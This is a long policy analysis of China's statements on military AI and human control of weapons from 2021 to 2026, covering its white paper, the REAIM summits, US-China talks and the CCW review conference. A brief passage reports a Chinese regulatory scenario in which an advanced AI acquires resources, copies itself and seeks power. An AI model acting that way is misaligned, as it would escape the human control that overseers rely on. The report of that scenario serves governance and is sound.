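The organizers of the summits can reasonably reject the charge that they bypassed the UN. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly did not consider the subject until 2024, and earlier discussions took place in groups outside the UN. China had submitted its own paper to the CCW in 2021, but the CCW covers conventional weapons and has no mandate for nuclear command. The Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the Assembly themselves.

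The white paper still matters as a statement of general policy. In an earlier chapter of the paper, China rejected "attempts to replace the UN platform" for arms control. Vice Foreign Minister Ma (2025) had made a similar case about AI in general that September in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, calling the UN the "main channel" and warning that governance must not be reserved for wealthy nations. Several officials and offices were giving the same reason by then, so it was more than a passing remark in one document.

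### "Human primacy" and "unauthorized actions"

The white paper has a three-paragraph section on military AI, after a short introduction that mentions drone swarms and AI-assisted systems in recent wars. The first paragraph contains two phrases that appear in neither the 2021 position paper nor the April submission.

China wrote that "human primacy must be upheld" and, in the same sentence, that human beings and not weapons should decide the outcome of a war. The second claim is an old idea in Chinese military thought. Mao Zedong argued in his 1938 lectures *On Protracted War*, when his forces had far fewer weapons than the Japanese, that weapons matter but people are decisive. In that tradition, the sentence is about what wins wars, though "human primacy" alone could mean that a person should make the important decisions in battle. The sentence may discourage an army from relying too heavily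 on machines, but it does not require anyone to choose or approve a target.

The other new phrase, "to prevent unauthorized actions", is the stated reason that all relevant weapon systems should be under human control. China did not define such actions, but elsewhere in the white paper it used "unauthorized" to describe launching nuclear missiles without orders, which suggests that it was thinking of obedience to the chain of command. In that sense, a drone that left its assigned area or that a hacker had taken over would be acting without authorization.

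How strict this requirement is depends on how specific an authorization has to be. Suppose a commander allows a swarm to destroy armored vehicles in one valley for two hours. If that order is enough, every strike within those limits is authorized, even though nobody has looked at the individual vehicles. If someone has to authorize each target, the requirement comes close to meaningful human control. The looser reading fits better with the 2021 paper, in which China treated control mainly as keeping machines from doing what their owners do not want.

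| Subject | Position paper, December 2021 | Submission, April 2025 | White paper section on military AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" | The same | "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions" |
| Suspension | Efforts to ensure it "at any time" | No mention | No mention |
| Responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility | The same | Humans bear "ultimate responsibility" |
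| Human-machine interaction | "necessary", over a weapon's whole life cycle | No mention | No mention |
| People | "people's well-being front and center" | People-centered approach, with human dignity and human rights | People-centered approach, with "human primacy" |
| Military advantage | States should not seek an absolute one | The same | No mention |
| Testing and quality | No explicit testing requirement | Testing according to risk | "quality control system" |
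| Training | Operators | Personnel in general | Education in ethics and security |

The most important omission is the suspension clause, which was the closest thing to a technical requirement in the 2021 paper. A critic could suspect that China dropped it because it was becoming inconvenient. Swarms and jammed radio links, both more common in recent wars, make it harder to promise that a person can always call off an attack.

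The evidence that China changed its policy is weak, however. Both 2025 documents cover weapons in only a few sentences, and Li Song's summary also left out suspension in 2021, when the clause was new. China's 2022 paper made the power to suspend a weapon part of what human control means. Under that definition, a later demand for human control includes that power even if it doesn't mention it.

China's other documents from the same months show that leaving out human control is weak evidence of a change in position. In October 2024, the Chinese delegation told the First Committee that weapon systems should remain under human control. In its statement to the committee a year later, China did not use the phrase and instead asked countries to use restraint in developing AI weapons. That request was not new, since Li had called for restraint in 2021, as the South China Morning Post reported. The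 white paper, published a month after the second statement, included human control again. On the same day, November 27, China also submitted its working paper to the CCW, which discusses military AI but does not call for human control.

The omission still matters to anyone who wants to hold China to its stated position. The white paper carries more political authority than the earlier papers, but a government could not quote it to show that China requires people to be able to stop a weapon. The government would have to cite the 2021 and 2022 papers, which China has not withdrawn.

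### What binds the Chinese army

The white paper contains a rare passage on China's own forces, while most of China's statements on military AI are about what "countries" should do. China wrote that it does not and will not take part in an AI arms race. It said it was developing its "military intelligence", meaning intelligent equipment and methods rather than espionage, in line with worldwide military trends and its own defense needs. It also described four safeguards: a quality control system, a mechanism for responding to risks, measures against proliferation, and education in military ethics and security.

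Any of these could support human control. For example, quality control might reveal that a drone does not respond to a recall signal in heavy rain, and training might teach an officer to doubt a recommended target. But China did not say which office checks a weapon, when the check takes place, or what happens to a weapon that fails. On quality control and risk response, it wrote only that it "highlights the necessity to establish" them, which describes an aim more than an existing procedure.

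In the white paper, China wrote that it has "strict laws and regulations and reliable technical means" for managing nuclear weapons safely in storage, transport and training. The section on military AI contains no equivalent claim.

The obvious comparison is the Pentagon's public directive on autonomy in weapons, which sets out a two-stage review by senior officials and assigns responsibility to particular offices. In November 2025 the American delegate told the First Committee that the US military had been the first in the world to issue such a policy. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and the reviews are not public, but outsiders can read what it requires and ask whether officials followed it.

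China cited no comparable rule in the April submission or in the white paper's section on military AI. An annex to the white paper lists only Chinese laws and regulations on nonproliferation and export controls. Its title limits it to those two subjects, so it is poor evidence that China has no rule on autonomous weapons. It also omits the regulations on the safe management of nuclear weapons that China mentioned in the main text.

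Outside researchers have mostly found a lack of information. Gerald Mako pointed to secrecy around China's legal reviews of new weapons, and the Tsinghua scholars Zhu and Su defended China's slower pace in writing rules without citing a published rule. These observations concern only what China publishes, and the Chinese army may well have internal orders on autonomous weapons, since armies leave many of their regulations unpublished.

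An internal order could restrain Chinese officers as effectively as a public one, but it would reassure other governments much less, because they could not tell what it requires or whether anyone follows it. In the white paper's passage on nuclear weapons, China argued that openness about "intentions and policies" currently has the most practical value, and that each country should decide on such openness voluntarily. It has treated military AI in much the same way, publishing its intention to keep weapons under human control but not the procedures its army is supposed to follow to do this.

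## February to June 2026: the A Coruña summit and China's criticism of US military AI

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Its final declaration contains more practical advice than either earlier summit text but received fewer endorsements. This time neither China nor the United States endorsed it, but China's delegate repeated that weapons must stay under human control. In March, after reports that American forces had used AI in Venezuela and Iran, China's Defense Ministry used the same principle to criticize the United States.

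### Thirty-five of 85 countries

Spain ran the summit with the Netherlands and South Korea, and more than 1,500 people registered, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). The organizers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and it lost some momentum in the delay, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

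On the last day, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, including Pakistan, Ukraine, Japan and most NATO members, but not India or Israel.

Reuters reported two reasons for the weak support. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments, which she did not name, were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

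### Human responsibility without "human control"

The REAIM declaration, *Pathways to Action*, has 28 paragraphs. Its endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including states, companies and universities, to take a series of steps. This wording is weaker than a promise, and many of the steps begin with "consider" or "encourage".

Three paragraphs of the declaration deal mainly with the human role. In the first, the endorsers want states and individuals to remain accountable for their decisions, including failures to act, throughout the life of a military AI system. They add that people and states bear legal and ethical responsibility, "rather than machines and algorithms". In another paragraph, they encourage clear chains of command, so that particular individuals are responsible for particular operations. They also suggest ways to establish afterward what happened, such as digital forensics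 and investigations. The declaration is more specific about responsibility than China's papers, which assign final responsibility to human beings in general.

According to the remaining paragraph, software that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operation, the system's function and abilities, and the people using it, including their training and fatigue. An officer twelve hours into a shift may approve recommendations they would have questioned earlier, so following this advice would mean reviewing duty rosters as well as software.

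The declaration does not use the phrase "human control". It lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI, but it does not require anyone to be able to direct or stop a weapon. Spain's Foreign Ministry came closer to China's language in its closing statement, which called for preserving human responsibility and control "at all times", especially over the use of force.

Most of the declaration is about running a weapons program. The endorsers recommend legal reviews, risk assessments, and rigorous testing of each system for defined uses. They also recommend audit trails, incident reporting, and a designated official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They suggest that countries share information about oversight and methods of legal review, visit each other's facilities, and arrange crisis communication. The sharing and the visits are subject to national security considerations.

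The declaration has no counterpart to the Seoul blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up by the Dutch government had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorize nuclear use, but the governments left it out. RSIS found this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It cited the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained. It was evidently unwilling to support broad language on nuclear command even at the UN, which makes it more likely that such language was an obstacle in Seoul too.

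### The two governments' positions

Neither government gave a public reason for declining to endorse the declaration. The United States' *Explanation of vote* at the UN the previous autumn had rejected UN control over AI but welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. The A Coruña summit was outside the UN, so this objection does not explain the American decision.

Washington's military policy offers a better clue to its motives. On January 9, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, released a new AI strategy that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allows "any lawful use" of AI. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an article in Just Security, an American online journal of law and security, notes that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. It also reports that work under the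 American Political Declaration stopped after the change of administration in 2025. These priorities suggest that the administration had little interest in a list of safeguards, but this is an inference.

China's position is clearer, though it doesn't explain the refusal either. Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. His speech, as reported by the department and translated by Geopolitechs, follows the five principles that the ministry had sent to the UN in April 2025. Li asked all countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to ensure that relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control". He also wanted the UN to play "its due role" and rules to be based on broad consensus.

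In this account, Li did not object to any part of the declaration or criticize the summit or its organizers. He asked for more on human control than the endorsers did. As in earlier Chinese statements, he did not define control or say which weapon systems are "relevant".

Li was unusually open about China's own plans. He said it would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese army's term for reorganizing its equipment and methods around AI, as it had earlier done around machines and then information networks. China would do this in line with global trends, its security needs and the practical requirements of its armed forces. He also said China would not engage in an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". China had made much the same promise about an arms race in its white paper the previous November.

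The promise is hard to test because following a global trend can produce an arms race even if no government wants one. If each army sets its pace by the others, all of them can truthfully say that they are only keeping up. At the summit, for example, Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that this made it urgent for others to develop military AI as well.

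The promise of "policy transparency" is also narrow, because China can keep it by publishing statements such as Li's. The declaration's endorsers had recommended sharing information about how a government oversees and reviews its systems in practice. China rarely shares such information.

### A Beijing Daily writer's reasons

Li gave no reasons for China's decision, but Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, did. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so Jin's article is unlikely to conflict with official thinking. But it is commentary, and the Foreign Ministry has not adopted its arguments to explain the decision. Geopolitechs summarized the article in English.

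According to Jin, China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use". This explanation is weak because the declaration is more detailed than the Hague call, which China endorsed, and China's own phrase "prudent and responsible" is at least as vague.

Jin also argued that the declaration had no mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology first, and so could entrench Western dominance. China wants states to renounce military advantage, which the endorsers did not do. They recognized "existing asymmetries" between countries and recommended help for developing ones, but help with training and procedures would not close the gap between the leading armies and the rest. Jin's argument fits China's long-standing complaints well, although the Hague call had not dealt with military advantage either.

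Jin also claimed that some provisions might embed ideological bias. He did not identify them, at least in the English summary. He may have meant the paragraph that calls for compliance with international human rights law. China's own submission to the UN had called for respect for human rights but had not mentioned international human rights law.

Jin's frankest argument was that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it independently, without "unreasonable rules". Foreign analysts had long suspected this motive, and Jin, writing for a party newspaper, presented it as a legitimate interest. He was harsher on the United States for wanting similar freedom, accusing it of preserving ambiguity about autonomous weapons and leaving space for "gray-zone" operations.

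Finally, Jin described two obstacles that the two countries shared. The first was that military AI is so secret that no one could easily verify compliance, and each side fears that the other would cheat. Jin called this a prisoner's dilemma, as did Brekelmans. The second was that the technology changes faster than the rules, so both countries saw the declaration as incomplete, non-binding and hardly worth signing.

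The point about verification is sound, but it applies equally to China's own demand for human control. An inspector could find a drone's recall button but could not tell whether its operators would have time to use it in battle. Jin's arguments are also in tension, because a declaration with no binding force can hardly deprive China of room to develop weapons. They are compatible only if China worried about political pressure. Other governments could ask an endorsing state for its audit records and legal reviews, even though no court could order it to produce them.

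### If Washington was not leading

Thirty-five countries endorsed the text of the A Coruña summit, but neither China nor the United States did. Both sent substantially smaller delegations than they had to Seoul, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Explanations of China's refusals often start from the view that it does not want to follow rules its main rival has promoted. The summit is a good test of this view because the United States had stopped promoting them, and China would have been the leading military power among the endorsing countries if it had joined.

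China can therefore refuse a text even when the United States does not lead the effort behind it. American leadership may still explain why China never joined the Political Declaration, which the United States wrote. Comparing the three meetings is more useful for understanding China's response to the summit texts.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
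| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Held outside the UN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US allies among the organizers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence on nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Mention of the Political Declaration | No | Yes | No |
| Practical measures | Few, and general | More, mostly as subjects for further talks | A long list for governments to carry out |

Only the last row matches China's choices, since China endorsed the most general text and declined the two more detailed ones. Afina's remark about discomfort with concrete policies supports this reading. The nuclear wording may have been China's main objection in Seoul, as Just Security wrote, but the A Coruña declaration contains no such wording, so China must have had another reason in 2026.

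The pattern is based on only three summits, and much else changed between 2023 and 2026. China itself also recommends several of the declaration's measures, including risk assessment, training and testing. It has said less about its legal reviews and oversight procedures, and endorsing the declaration would have invited questions about them.

Alternatively, China may have declined because the United States did. Governments could foresee before the summit that Washington would decline, and Beijing may have seen no point in accepting advice that its rival ignored. This would be a prisoner's dilemma of the kind Jin and Brekelmans described. However, it cannot explain why China declined in Seoul, where the United States endorsed the text.

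Some Chinese experts may also object to smaller powers writing the rules. In a lecture at Tsinghua University on June 30, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, said China and the United States should lead the rule-making rather than wait for Europe (Yang 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Zhou was not speaking for the government, which officially favors the UN and a greater voice for developing countries.

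### March 11: "human primacy" as criticism

Five weeks after the summit, a reporter asked China's Defense Ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the US military's extensive use of AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon's demand had led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) explains that Anthropic insisted on keeping its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that the US government then told agencies to phase out the company's products.

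In reply, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, criticized the unrestricted military use of AI, its use to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it "excessively affect war decisions", and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said these practices would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and could make the technology run out of control. He also warned that the catastrophe in the film *The Terminator* might come true. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* opened with this warning, while Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) omitted it.

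Jiang then gave China's position, that "human primacy" must be upheld in military AI and all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The demand about weapon systems appears only in the English version of the ministry's bilingual statement. In Chinese, Jiang did not mention weapon systems and said that military uses of AI should be "led by humans" (由人主导), which the translators rendered as "human primacy". The difference probably does not reflect a change of policy, since other Chinese officials demanded human control of weapons both before and after the statement. But anyone quoting the demand to Chinese officials would do better to cite a text that contains it in both languages.

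The ministry's spokesman Wu Qian had used the same vocabulary in November 2023, when he offered to work with others on common rules, according to the ministry's transcript. But Jiang used these ideas to condemn US conduct during a war. American and Israeli forces were bombing Iran at the time, and US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets there (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

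Jiang offered no evidence that an American algorithm had decided to kill anyone, and software that helps identify targets can leave the decision to a person. His complaint about excessive influence is harder to dismiss. If a program proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer has twenty seconds for each, the officer formally makes the decision, but the program strongly influences it. However, Jiang set no limit for "excessively", so the word can describe whatever the other side does.

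Jiang's criticism works only if the principle behind it applies to every country, including China. If algorithms must not determine life and death, a person has to decide before a weapon kills. This is stricter than China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, which did not require a person to approve a target. A drone that chose and attacked a soldier while a supervisor only watched could meet the 2022 standard, but it is hard to reconcile with Jiang's words. China could reply that the commander who released the drone had made the decision, but the United States could say the same about its own systems.

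Jiang's remark about war decisions also extends the principle from weapons to the software that advises commanders, which the 2021 sentence on human control probably did not cover. The Chinese army has a strong interest in such software. If combat becomes as fast as the army's newspaper predicted in 2021, officers will be able to do little more than accept the software's recommendations.

None of this is legally binding on China, and a spokesman's reply carries less authority than a white paper. Jiang's reply still carries some extra weight because it came from the ministry that speaks for the armed forces rather than from diplomats in Geneva. But he did not announce any rule for Chinese forces or say whether a Chinese company could refuse to let the army use its AI in autonomous weapons.

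### June 15: Shen Jian at the UN

From June 15 to 17, governments met in Geneva for the first UN talks devoted to military AI as a whole. The United States did not attend. The General Assembly had arranged these "informal exchanges" in its 2025 resolution, and they could not produce binding decisions. According to Klare, participants discussed measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

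The voluntary pledge closely resembled Jiang's statement about life and death. China could easily have turned its criticism of the United States into a commitment of its own by supporting the pledge, but accounts of the meeting do not record that it did.

Most of the states wanted a new UN process, and many favored a working group open to all members, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). China supported the idea of a new process. Its delegation also accused the United States, which was absent, of overseeing its AI companies too weakly. In March, China had complained that the Pentagon wanted companies to drop their restrictions. A government can supervise companies too little and still press them to serve the army, so the two criticisms are compatible, but they would call for different remedies. Just Security expected China to be cautious about any quick step that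 might constrain its military advantages. Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

Ambassador Shen Jian spoke for China on the first day. According to a summary by Fudan University, he called military AI an "irreversible trend", much as Li had in A Coruña, and asked states to be prudent and responsible and to uphold humanitarian principles. He said all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". The summary includes no definition of control and no procedure for checking it.

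Shen also asked for a consensus-based governance framework with universal participation. Consensus would give each participant, including China, more power to block an outcome than the General Assembly's ordinary rules do. The United States had stayed away that week, so universal participation was already impossible.

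## September to November 2026: talks with the United States and the Geneva weapons conference

Xi Jinping met President Trump twice in the autumn of 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. During the week of the Shenzhen meeting, governments met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions, but China's published account of the meeting contains no such agreement. The Geneva conference ended with a plan for two more years of talks.

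### An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents

Xi and Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Shortly before the meeting, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argued that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military innovation. It also said that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions had taken "a year of grinding diplomacy".

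Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China published the outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up the dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used almost the same wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said both sides had agreed to use that term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but China's text uses "AI". The discrepancy is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on either government's account alone.

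Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what the two sides would tell each other. If a software fault sent a Chinese drone out of its assigned area and toward an American ship, China might want to warn Washington quickly that nobody had ordered the flight, but the September texts do not indicate whether the AI channel is meant for such cases.

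According to China's list of outcomes, the two countries' armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described this as speeding up work already under way. China did not connect the memorandum with AI, and its list mentions neither military AI nor human control. Xi did raise human control during the visit, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), but as a principle for developing AI in general.

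Both arrangements could still be useful for military AI. A working hotline limits the damage after people have lost control of a weapon. But it sets no requirements for how an army designs or uses the weapon, so it does not put China's principle into practice.

### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

The presidents met again on November 19, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presented this as Xi's remark and used the word "agreed" only for drawing up an action plan on "strategic stability". It recorded no comment on AI from Trump, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation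 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

Xi's sentence is nearly identical to one in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which covers AI in general. It also reflects Chinese regulators' newer concern that AI could escape human control. Since September 2024, their safety framework has included a scenario in which an advanced AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The reference to "safety risks" in Shenzhen fits that concern better than it fits human approval of airstrikes. It does not exclude weapons, but it does not show that Xi made a promise about them.

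On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of November 19 does not mention any agreement on military decisions.

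Bessent also described the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing.

| Account | Wording | What it would cover | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, November 19 | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | AI in general | Written, as Xi's own remark |
| Bessent, November 20 | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Every military decision by AI, large or small | Spoken |
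| Bessent, same interview | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, but perhaps from start to finish | Spoken |
| Bessent, same interview | No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations | Spoken |

The last version requires very little. No government is likely to let software start a war or a large offensive by itself, and a president who orders an attack is involved in launching it. That version would still allow two hundred drones to spend six hours choosing and destroying targets that no person had looked at. The first version would prevent this if "involved" meant that someone must consider each target, but the word also covers an officer who only watches a screen.

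Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is not responsible for American weapons, and his remark on television does not change the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which allows "any lawful use" of AI.

Still, Bessent probably did not invent the exchange. He had just returned from the meeting and had worked on the incident channel before the September summit. Xi would also have found the principle Bessent described easy to accept after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But that statement is much stronger evidence of a commitment than Bessent's account, because both governments published it. After Shenzhen, other governments can quote Bessent to Washington, but they cannot quote China's account of the meeting to Beijing in the same way, because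 it does not mention military decisions.

After the Seoul summit, Tong Zhao suggested that China withholds agreement on military AI to protest American chip controls. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad. If Bessent's account is right, Xi accepted a principle on military AI that same week despite the new restrictions. But an understanding that is missing from China's account of the meeting commits China to little, so China might still refuse to sign a detailed text in protest at the controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the principle in a joint text.

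### What a written agreement would have to settle

Chinese and American experts have discussed military AI unofficially for years. CISS, the Tsinghua University center, has worked on the subject with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

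To make Bessent's version specific, the two governments would first have to decide which actions are "major". They could list types of action, such as attacks on another country's territory or on its early-warning satellites. A list would be easier to apply than the word "major", but each side would try to leave out the actions it most wanted to automate.

They would also have to say what the person does. In the two hundred drones example, a commander might approve the whole operation, each group of targets, or every strike. China's 2022 paper required only that people be able to use a weapon reliably and suspend it, so approving the whole operation might be enough if the drones could still be recalled. Such approval would not meet the standard that China's Defense Ministry applied to the United States in March 2026, when its spokesman condemned giving algorithms power over life and death.

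China has written more precise rules for civilian AI. In May 2026, its cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reported that developers must get better at detecting improper behavior by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. If that last rule applied to weapons, an operator would have the final say over a drone's choice of target, which would be stricter than anything in China's military papers. China has not presented the guidelines as a model for its army.

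Verification would remain the hardest part, because neither army is likely to let the other's officers inspect a command post during an exercise. The two armies could at least describe their approval procedures to each other, or explain how a particular type of drone behaves when it loses contact. Even that would be new, since China has so far published principles rather than procedures.

### October: human control becomes a heading

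At the UN, Chinese diplomats continued to speak directly about weapons. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. On October 8, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, addressed the General Assembly's First Committee.

China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reported that Sun Xiaobo set out four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He said that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" and that humans must remain the "ultimate responsible actors". He also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority".

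Most of this repeats the 2021 position paper. "Differentiated regulation" appears to be another name for the paper's tiered regulation, and Sun still did not explain which weapons are "relevant". But Sun's list gives human control more prominence by putting it first, when China's lists of principles from 2024 and 2025 had no separate heading for it.

Sun also wanted the UN to help develop international rules, and asked for a balance between security regulation, technological development and peaceful uses. This request gives China a reason to resist rules it considers too restrictive, as its warning about impeding AI did in 2018.

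China Daily's report does not mention how China intended to vote on that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. China had abstained on all three earlier ones. Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that China abstained in the First Committee in 2023 because it disagreed with parts of the text on "characteristics and definitions". Her explanation is not official, but it matches China's long-standing demand that states define the weapons before they regulate them.

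### The experts' report in September

The GGE had until September 2026 to finish a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to SIPRI, the group's main question is whether new regulation is needed, which could be a political agreement or a new, legally binding protocol to the CCW. Just Security noted that the group's mandate might not continue, since the parties would decide on it at the Seventh Review Conference in November.

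The group adopted a report that Magnus Løvold, who covers disarmament for the advocacy group Lex International, called "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). American and Russian opposition stalled the talks, according to the OECD's *US and Russia Block Progress on International Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Neither account names China among the states that weakened the report.

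Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said in Beijing in June that countries broadly agreed that humanitarian law must apply to AI weapons and that humans must keep control over the use of force, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. He also thought a global convention was unrealistic in the current political climate. By November, governments therefore disagreed mostly about whether to make these principles binding.

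### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate. They wanted a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supported the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

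A majority is not enough in the CCW. The conference opened on Monday, November 16, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. From Thursday on, the supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold reconstructed the drafts:

| Time | Text under discussion | What the supporters had lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
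| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives | Agreement on both the verb and the type of document |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules would come only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Several versions, ending with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol" |
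| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any statement that the instrument would be binding |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" in any form, and delegates said in the corridors that its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations. This is hearsay, but it would explain why earlier concessions on the type of document did not help.

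The change of verb alone matters less than the headlines suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But that mandate specified a convention. The parties in Geneva replaced the verb and removed the words that pointed toward a treaty, so nothing in the Geneva mandate now commits them to binding rules.

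They did make some progress. The experts had been working on elements for an instrument, and they are now tasked with producing the instrument itself by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Campaigners were much more critical. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

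### What the mandate leaves open

The parties can still choose between a treaty and a political declaration. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the compromise as a two-year period in which countries can suggest regulations that could be binding or optional. A declaration would have a similar legal effect to the REAIM texts, but all the CCW parties would have to accept it.

The mandate leaves the content just as open. Because it omits the words "prohibitions and restrictions", it does not require the parties to ban any autonomous weapon or limit the use of one. They could produce a document that only explains how existing law applies. China's 2022 proposal to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate the others would go further, although it defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly. China could make that proposal again, because the mandate does not exclude prohibitions.

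The mandate, as Løvold quotes it, does not contain the phrase "human control". The parties can therefore spend the next two years on the old dispute over whether to say "control" or "judgment", and how much of either to require. They also have to define the weapons. Even if they agree on both, any party can block the result when they meet to adopt it.

### China's part in Geneva

Reports of the conference blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Løvold's account does not mention China, and ABC News did not name it among the states that blocked stronger language. China was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations. Neither account includes an explanation from China or records whether it joined the majority that supported negotiations.

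Because the parties decide by consensus, they could not have adopted the mandate over a formal Chinese objection. China therefore accepted it, or at least did not block it, but this is weak evidence of what China wanted. A government that favored negotiations would have accepted the weak text as better than nothing, as many did. A government that opposed them could have stayed silent and let Russia object and take the blame.

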